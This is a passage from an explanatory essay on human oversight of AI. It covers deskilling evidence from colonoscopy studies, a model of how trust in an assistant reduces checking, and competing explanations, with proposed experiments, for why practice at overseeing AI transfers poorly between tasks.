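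The evidence for a loss of skill is weaker than the evidence from the mathematics trial because the study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the AI arrived. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the busier schedule may have affected how the doctors worked.

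The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. The centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which is what regression to the mean would produce. The largest fall was 12.1 percentage points, at a centre where the rate had started at 39.7 per cent. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described it as designed to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

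*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study, found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors before they had an AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the AI | After its removal |
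|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors appear to have kept more than half of their gain largely because the three who had found polyps least often at the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, and so counted for less in the group's average. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 1.03 times the odds at the start, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.34. These doctors had also gained well over a year of experience between the two phases, which could have hidden a loss.

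Among the experienced doctors, the odds after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less watchful without losing the ability to find adenomas.

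### Missed polyps and false marks

Both colonoscopy studies measured unaided work. A doctor who oversees a polyp detector has to find the polyps it misses and dismiss the harmless tissue it marks. Searching without an AI is good practice for finding missed polyps, but a doctor's skill at it is weak evidence of how well they judge a mark already on the screen.

Sharing the work with an AI may also change which skills doctors practise. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors with a reliable detector may search less and concentrate more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They call this *skill reallocation* and consider it dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring performance separately with and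 without the AI and scheduling regular practice without it.

Reallocation is possible, but the Polish study did not observe it. An experiment by Troya and colleagues, cited in another letter in the same exchange, points to a less favourable change. With an AI, doctors moved their eyes less over the bowel wall and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. If that happens in practice, both parts of the doctor's oversight could suffer while the AI is on, and an unaided detection rate would not show the problem with false marks.

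### How checking might build retained skill

Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tries to explain why accurate help might leave people with less skill. It concerns people who see an AI assistant's verdict while judging whether evidence supports a claim, and who then read a correct explanation from another source. Trattner proposes that people retain a rule mainly by trying to apply it to the evidence themselves, which he calls a *check*, and much less by seeing or giving the right answer. People who think an assistant is reliable check less, so they could learn less with a better assistant.

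One of Trattner's examples is the claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly, where the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgement, because the finding may not hold for people unlike those in the trial. The assistant correctly says that the evidence is insufficient.

If a person only has to give a verdict, they can copy the assistant's without reading about the trial. Trattner suggests asking instead which change to the trial would change the right response: testing adults who don't exercise regularly, testing younger athletes, running it for ten weeks instead of eight, or measuring cycling instead of running. Only the first would. The person can't get this answer from the assistant's verdict, so they have to compare the people in the trial with the people in the claim.

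The probability that someone checks is

q = T + (1 − T) × h.

T is 1 if the task requires the check and 0 if the answer can be copied. The quantity h lies between 0 and 1. It falls as the assistant seems more reliable or the check takes more effort, and rises with the person's confidence in her own judgement. When T is 1, q is 1 whatever the value of h, provided the person makes an honest attempt.

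Perceived reliability starts from what people hear about the assistant and moves with what they see:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) / (κ + verdicts seen).

Here κ is the number of verdicts that the initial statement is worth. Suppose a person hears that the assistant is wrong one time in five, and κ is 10. Her perceived reliability starts at 0.8. After ten correct verdicts it is (8 + 10) / 20 = 0.9. With values for h chosen from the ranges in Trattner's simulations, an average person would check this often:

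| What the person believes | Answer can be copied | Task requires the check |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is always right | 12% | 100% |
| It is wrong one time in five | 50% | 100% |
| It is wrong one time in ten, after ten correct verdicts | 27% | 100% |

Each check adds one unit of strength to the person's memory of the rule, and reading an explanation without a check adds less. If reading adds 0.2 units, someone who believes the assistant is always right gains on average 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.2, or about 0.3 units, from each claim she could copy. She gains a full unit from each claim she has to check. These gains fade with time. She would give the right verdict during practice either way, so the difference would not appear in her accuracy then.

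### What would count against the theory

The theory's most distinctive claim is that a check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it. Trattner proposes an experiment with an assistant that never errs. Some participants are told that it is always right and others that it sometimes errs. Within each group, some get tasks they can complete by copying the assistant's answers, and others get tasks that require the check. Months later, everyone judges new claims without the assistant.

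If people can copy the assistant's answers, those warned to expect errors should do better later, because they will have checked more. If the task requires checking, the warning should make no difference. It would count against the theory if the warning gave no benefit on tasks that allowed copying, or if it changed later judgement by more than a small margin, fixed in advance, on tasks that required checking. Either result would count only if the warning had made people doubt the assistant. The second would also count only if warned and unwarned people had made real attempts equally often. Trattner considers the benefit of a warning his riskiest prediction about the direction of an effect, partly because the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment learned more from an aid's failures than from a warning.

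A favourable result would be less decisive. Doubt might also make each check more thorough, so that people learn more from it. In Trattner's simulations, even when doubt doubled the learning from each check, people with the warning typically ended up only 0.9 percentage points ahead on tasks that required checking. An experiment would need about 530 people in each group to show that the difference is smaller than two points, and it could still miss a 0.9-point effect.

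Trattner simulated the model with 1,000 sets of assumed values and collected no data from people. In the simulations, tasks that required the check improved later accuracy by a median of 5.8 points, and the warning improved it by 2.4 points with tasks that people could copy. The model's assumptions imply that both help, and the size of the benefit depends on the values chosen.

The mathematics trial fits the theory, since GPT Tutor's hints made answers harder to copy. But the trial didn't measure how often students checked anything, and older theories also predict that people learn more by working out an answer than by receiving it. The consultants' trial didn't provide the rule-by-rule feedback that the theory assumes. The theory also doesn't cover what happens to skills people already have, so it can't explain a decline among experienced colonoscopists.

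The model also doesn't yet explain how a person recognises which rule a new claim calls for, which overseers need to do. It supplies the rule and predicts whether she will remember and use it. With a claim about a reading app, for example, she may need to recognise that the answer depends on who took part in the trial and not on how long the trial lasted.

Trattner infers that if people check equally often when they use an assistant again, those who retained more should reject more of its wrong verdicts without rejecting more of its right ones. But people may not check equally often. Someone who remembers the rule about who took part in a trial, but has come to trust the assistant, may never look at who took part.

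## Explanations for partial or absent transfer

A person can miss an AI's error because she doesn't know the right answer, because she doesn't realise that something she knows applies, or because a check doesn't seem worth the effort. Each produces the same low test score but calls for a different remedy. The practised and tested tasks may also have little in common, or skill may carry over but the tests may be too short to show it.

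| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The tasks share few elements | Practice helps more when the two tasks are more alike |
| The tasks need different knowledge | People improve when they get the missing knowledge |
| People don't recognise that their knowledge applies | A reminder helps, even though it teaches nothing new |
| Checking costs too much | People catch more errors when checks are easier or mistakes matter more |
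| Noisy tests hide the transfer | Longer tests show stronger correlations |

### Shared elements and shared processing

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, had people practise marking every word on a page that contained both an e and an s, and tested them before and after on marking other things. From this and similar experiments, they concluded that practice at one task rarely brings equal improvement at another. When people practised estimating the areas of rectangles, for example, all but one improved less at judging other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth also concluded that improvement probably spreads only where the two tasks have identical elements.

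Two tasks can also use the same material but require doing different things with it. Matuschak's *Transfer-appropriate processing* describes an experiment by Morris and colleagues (1977) in which people studied words by thinking about either their meaning or their rhymes. Those who had thought about rhymes did better on a later rhyming test. Similarly, someone who predicts what price a model will give an apartment adds up the model's numbers, while someone who checks the price compares it with what apartments usually cost.

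It is hard to know in advance which tasks involve similar processing. Franks, Bilbrey and colleagues (2000), in *Transfer-appropriate processing (TAP) and repetition priming*, quote two critics who called the idea "almost untestable" for this reason. They reply that it is a principle for designing research, not a model of memory, and they use a design that measures how much the processing in two tasks overlaps. People judged words in one way, such as whether each contained an E, and later judged old and new words in the same way or a different one, such as whether each named something alive. They responded faster to words they had seen before. This advantage was largest when the judgement was the same, and smaller or absent when it was different, depending on which two judgements were paired.

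Researchers could measure oversight tasks in the same way, using new cases in the test so that scores reflect skill rather than memory of particular items. Suppose practice at finding errors raises people's scores by 10 points on finding errors and 3 on diagnosis, while practice at diagnosis raises them by 10 points on diagnosis and 6 on finding errors. The overlap is then 30 per cent from finding errors to diagnosis and 60 per cent from diagnosis to finding errors. If these figures correctly predicted the results with another system, that would support the explanation.

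Shared elements explain well why engineering students who had experienced missed alarms watched more closely for missed alarms but did not check the aid's diagnoses more. They can explain Kessel and Wickens's asymmetry only if steering involves most of what watching requires, but watching involves little of what steering requires. That is plausible, but easy to say after seeing the results. A lack of shared elements can explain an absence of benefit, but not why people who saw the apartment model's formula became worse at correcting its large mistake.

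### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the truth

Different tasks can also require different facts. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things a person might know about a case: what is true, what the model will say, and whether the two differ. They reviewed 32 papers and found that every behavioural test of understanding measured one of these. Doing the task unaided tests knowledge of the truth, forward simulation tests knowledge of the model, and failure anticipation and error detection test knowledge of where the model is wrong.

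Suppose an AI files a newspaper article under sport whenever it contains the word "basketball".

| Article | AI files it under sport | It belongs under sport | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a basketball final | Yes | Yes | No |
| Profits of a company that makes basketball shoes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report on a tennis final | No | Yes | Yes |
| Profits of a bank | No | No | No |

Someone who knows the AI's rule can predict all four of its answers. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who sees "basketball" only as a string of bits. The alien could still get a perfect score on forward simulation by looking for that string. But the rule gives the alien no way to tell which answers are wrong, because only one of the two articles that the AI files under sport belongs there, and so does one of the two that it leaves out. A person who can read knows where each article belongs, and can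 find the errors by comparing the second column with the third.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this point. An explanation calculated only from the model can help people predict the model's answer. Once they can see that answer, though, the explanation cannot help them find the truth or the model's errors unless they know something about the subject. The proof assumes that the model's answer is already the best it can give, so the explanation adds no information about the right answer, as in Hullman's argument.

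People can use their knowledge to judge whether the model relied on something relevant and whether it used it sensibly. The apartment researchers judged how sensibly the formula used the number of bathrooms when they saw that it added $350,000 for each one. Someone without such knowledge can still use the model's record. Chen and colleagues suggest telling people, for example, that a model is right 90 per cent of the time when it relies on a particular word. Whoever calculates that figure has to know the right answers to past cases, but the overseer doesn't. The same is true of lessons about where an AI fails.

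Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people predicted from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000. A simulated AI gave its answer and showed which of the two it had relied on. For 106 people, the researchers replaced the labels "age" and "education" with "A" and "B". These people agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw the real labels. A group of 70 people who thought that education mattered more than age and that both raised income agreed with the same set of answers 91 per cent of the time when the AI relied on education and 84 per cent when it relied on age. People evidently used what they knew to judge the AI. But the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that their knowledge helped them catch errors.

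The idea that different tasks need different knowledge fits Landeweerd's finding that trainees' picture of a plant's layout was associated with their performance in diagnosis, and their grasp of how the plant worked with their performance in correction. It also explains why a formula could help people predict a model without helping them correct it, though again not why the formula made them worse at correcting it. Missing knowledge also cannot explain errors that people would recognise at once if they thought of them. For example, some programmers did not correct a function that ignored refunds, although they presumably knew that a refund reduces a bill.

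### Knowing that the AI is wrong without knowing the answer

Someone who anticipates an AI's failures well may still lack the knowledge to answer those cases better. Mira and Nils use an AI that is right on 80 per cent of cases. Each of them flags 70 per cent of its errors and 10 per cent of its correct answers, a d′ of about 1.8, and then answers the flagged cases without its help. Among the flagged cases, Mira correctly answers 25 per cent of those the AI got wrong and 60 per cent of those it got right. Nils, who knows the subject better, correctly answers 90 and 95 per cent.

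| Right answers in 1,000 cases | Mira | Nils |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct answer from the AI | 720 | 720 |
| Flags a correct answer, and is right alone | 48 | 76 |
| Flags an error, and is right alone | 35 | 126 |
| Total | 803 | 922 |

Mira's team accuracy is 80.3 per cent, hardly better than the AI's, while Nils's is 92.2 per cent. If Mira passed her flagged cases to Nils and he did as well on them as on his own, her team accuracy would also be 92.2 per cent.

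Suppose a course had taught Nils and Mira to flag errors. Before the course, they both flagged 40 per cent of the AI's errors and 5 per cent of its correct answers, a d′ of about 1.4. If their accuracy on flagged cases stayed the same, the course would raise Nils's team accuracy from 87.0 to 92.2 per cent and lower Mira's from 80.4 to 80.3. A researcher who measured only team accuracy in people like Mira would conclude that the course had failed, however many people took part. Even if Mira flagged every error and nothing else, her team accuracy would be only 85 per cent.

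Stringham and colleagues suspected that this had happened with the lessons about GPT-3.5. They describe it as an open problem how to help people who recognise that they shouldn't use the AI but cannot do the task themselves. Researchers can measure recognising such cases and doing the task separately, by recording which cases people flag and how well they then answer them. An employer can still benefit from overseers who have only the first skill by giving them someone to refer cases to.

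### Knowledge that people don't think to use

Psychologists can test whether people lack knowledge or fail to use it by giving them a hint. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, so the solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some people had first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. They tended to find the solution if they got a hint to use the story. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the experiment and found that people without the hint did no better than people who had never read the story.

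In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) tested students who had read two such stories. About 10 per cent of similar students solve the puzzle without reading a story.

| What students did after reading the stories | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Compared them, then tried the puzzle at once | 47% | 68% |
| Did not compare them, then tried the puzzle at once | 16% | 74% |
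| Compared them, then tried the puzzle about 30 minutes later | 11% | 71% |
| Compared them, then tried the puzzle a week later | 7% | 47% |

In the 30-minute group, which filled in an unrelated questionnaire before the puzzle, 60 per cent of students found the solution only after the hint. They had apparently kept the knowledge they needed without realising that it applied. Another 29 per cent did not find the solution even with the hint, and may have forgotten the stories or never understood what they had in common. Some students might have succeeded on a second attempt without a hint, so the share who needed it is probably a little below 60 per cent.

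Research on analogical transfer suggests that a course should teach each kind of AI failure with more than one example. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that stating the general principle did little to help people solve a puzzle if they had read one analogous story, but helped a great deal if they had read two. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak improved unprompted use of the stories, even after a week. They gave students three stories with detailed questions, and reworded the puzzle to emphasise the feature it shared with the stories. Trainers can use several examples and detailed questions, but they can't reword the cases that overseers will meet at work.

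The red message in the apartment experiment acted much like a hint, since it pointed to numbers people could already see. The students who learned about GPT-3.5 instead applied lessons too broadly, and a general reminder to use the lessons might have made this worse.

Not recognising that earlier practice applies can't explain Kessel and Wickens's results. Their participants looked for the same failure on the same equipment throughout, so they hardly needed to be told that the earlier sessions were relevant. This explanation can't account for Mira's results either, because she recognises most of the AI's errors.

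### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide how much to check by weighing the effort against the benefit. If checking an AI's explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80 per cent, suggested an exit. Some people also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. In the first study, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but people accepted fewer wrong answers with it in mazes of 50 by 50. The researchers had expected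 it to help in the 25 by 25 mazes too, so the results only partly matched their prediction. In later studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check and when a right answer earned more money.

The path was easy to check because everyone knows that a route can't go through a wall. Errors are harder to see in most explanations, including the apartment formula.

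If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in this way, a more accurate AI does not necessarily reduce the errors in the final work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a mathematical model of how long a worker should check. In a simplified version, each minute of checking halves the chance that a function contains an error the programmer has missed. She stops when that chance reaches 1 per cent, because another minute of checking would not be worth the time. If the agent gets 16 per cent of functions wrong, she checks each one for four minutes. If it gets 4 per cent wrong, she checks each one for two. The better agent saves her time, but 1 per cent of the functions are still faulty when she hands them in.

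If she believes the agent is wrong 4 per cent of the time when the true figure is 16, she stops checking after two minutes, and 4 per cent of the functions she hands in are faulty. Making the code easier to check reduces both the time she spends and the errors she misses. These predictions depend on an assumption about how quickly checking finds errors. *Counting the Bandages* reports that under two other assumptions, the time spent checking no longer follows the same rule and the rate of missed errors changes with the AI's accuracy. The paper tests two of its predictions on AI reviewers, and people may behave differently.

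People who do a task equally well can also get different results when they oversee an AI doing it, because checking takes some of them more effort. In the formal model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), only a worker's efficiency at the task matters before she has an AI, but once she hands work to it, the effort she needs for checking matters too. Quick checks find obvious errors, while deeper ones may require her to redo a calculation or consult an expert. A worker who skips checks may also end up knowing less, if Verification Learning Theory is right that people learn a rule mainly by applying it themselves.

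Cost doesn't easily explain why the programmers missed silent defects. They usually did more than the required checks, but not the ones that would have exposed the defect. More money might have paid for more tests, but not necessarily one that included a refund. Cost also can't easily explain why practice at steering helped people watch better than practice at watching did, since watching cost the same in both groups.

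### Transfer that noisy tests hide

A weak correlation between scores on two tasks could mean that luck mostly determined the scores. By the reliability formula, an observed correlation of 0.1 implies a true correlation of 0.5 if both tests have a reliability of 0.2, but only about 0.13 if both have a reliability of 0.8. The correlation of 0.11 between programmers' results on two silent defects is therefore weak evidence against a general skill at finding such defects.

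Noise is a poor explanation for weak transfer when a test predicts later scores on the same task but not scores on another. In centaur chess, for example, where people play with the help of chess programs, players' earlier results predicted their later ones, but their ratings in ordinary chess, which are based on many games, hardly did. The strength of the programs can explain this difference, but unreliable scores can't.

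Noise affects group averages less, though it may have hidden some transfer from watching to steering in Kessel and Wickens's small groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the harm from the apartment formula in three large experiments, so noise is much less likely to explain that result.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Suppose programmers practise predicting the library agent's code and then do badly at finding silent defects in new functions. Researchers give everyone a second attempt at every function, including the sound ones, so that the second attempt doesn't reveal a defect. They assign each programmer at random to one kind of help and compare the improvement with that of programmers who get no help.

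| Help on the second attempt | Likely reason for the first failure if this help works |
|---|---|
| A bonus for each correct judgement | Checking had not seemed worth the effort |
| A reminder that the agent's habits from the practice may matter | Programmers knew the habits but hadn't thought of them |
| The correct outputs for a set of revealing inputs | Programmers did not know what to test or what the answer should be |

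The kinds of help overlap in their effects, so the pattern of results matters more than any single one. A reminder also makes checking easier by narrowing the search, but if it helps and the bonus does not, a failure of recognition is a more likely explanation than the effort of checking. Correct outputs make checking easier and draw attention to the right cases, so they would help under almost any explanation. Improvement from them is evidence of missing knowledge only if the bonus and the reminder both fail. Researchers could then find out which knowledge was missing by giving some programmers the correct outputs for ordinary inputs and others a list of revealing inputs without the answers.

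Skill may fail to transfer because two tasks have too little in common or because people don't recognize what they have in common. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could hide the same fault in a program that looks different. The library agent charged for three free days once a book was late enough, and a parking program could charge for a free first hour once a car had stayed long enough. If programmers miss the parking fault but find it after being reminded of the library program, they learned something that applies to both. If the reminder makes no difference but practice with other parking programs does, they probably learned something specific to library fines.

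Noise requires a different check. Researchers would need each programmer to judge enough functions to split into two sets, and would then test whether scores on one set predicted scores on the other. If they did, and prediction scores were equally reliable, a weak correlation between predicting the code and finding its defects would mean that the two skills were largely separate. If they did not, researchers could learn little from the correlation, but they could still learn from the average effect of each kind of help.
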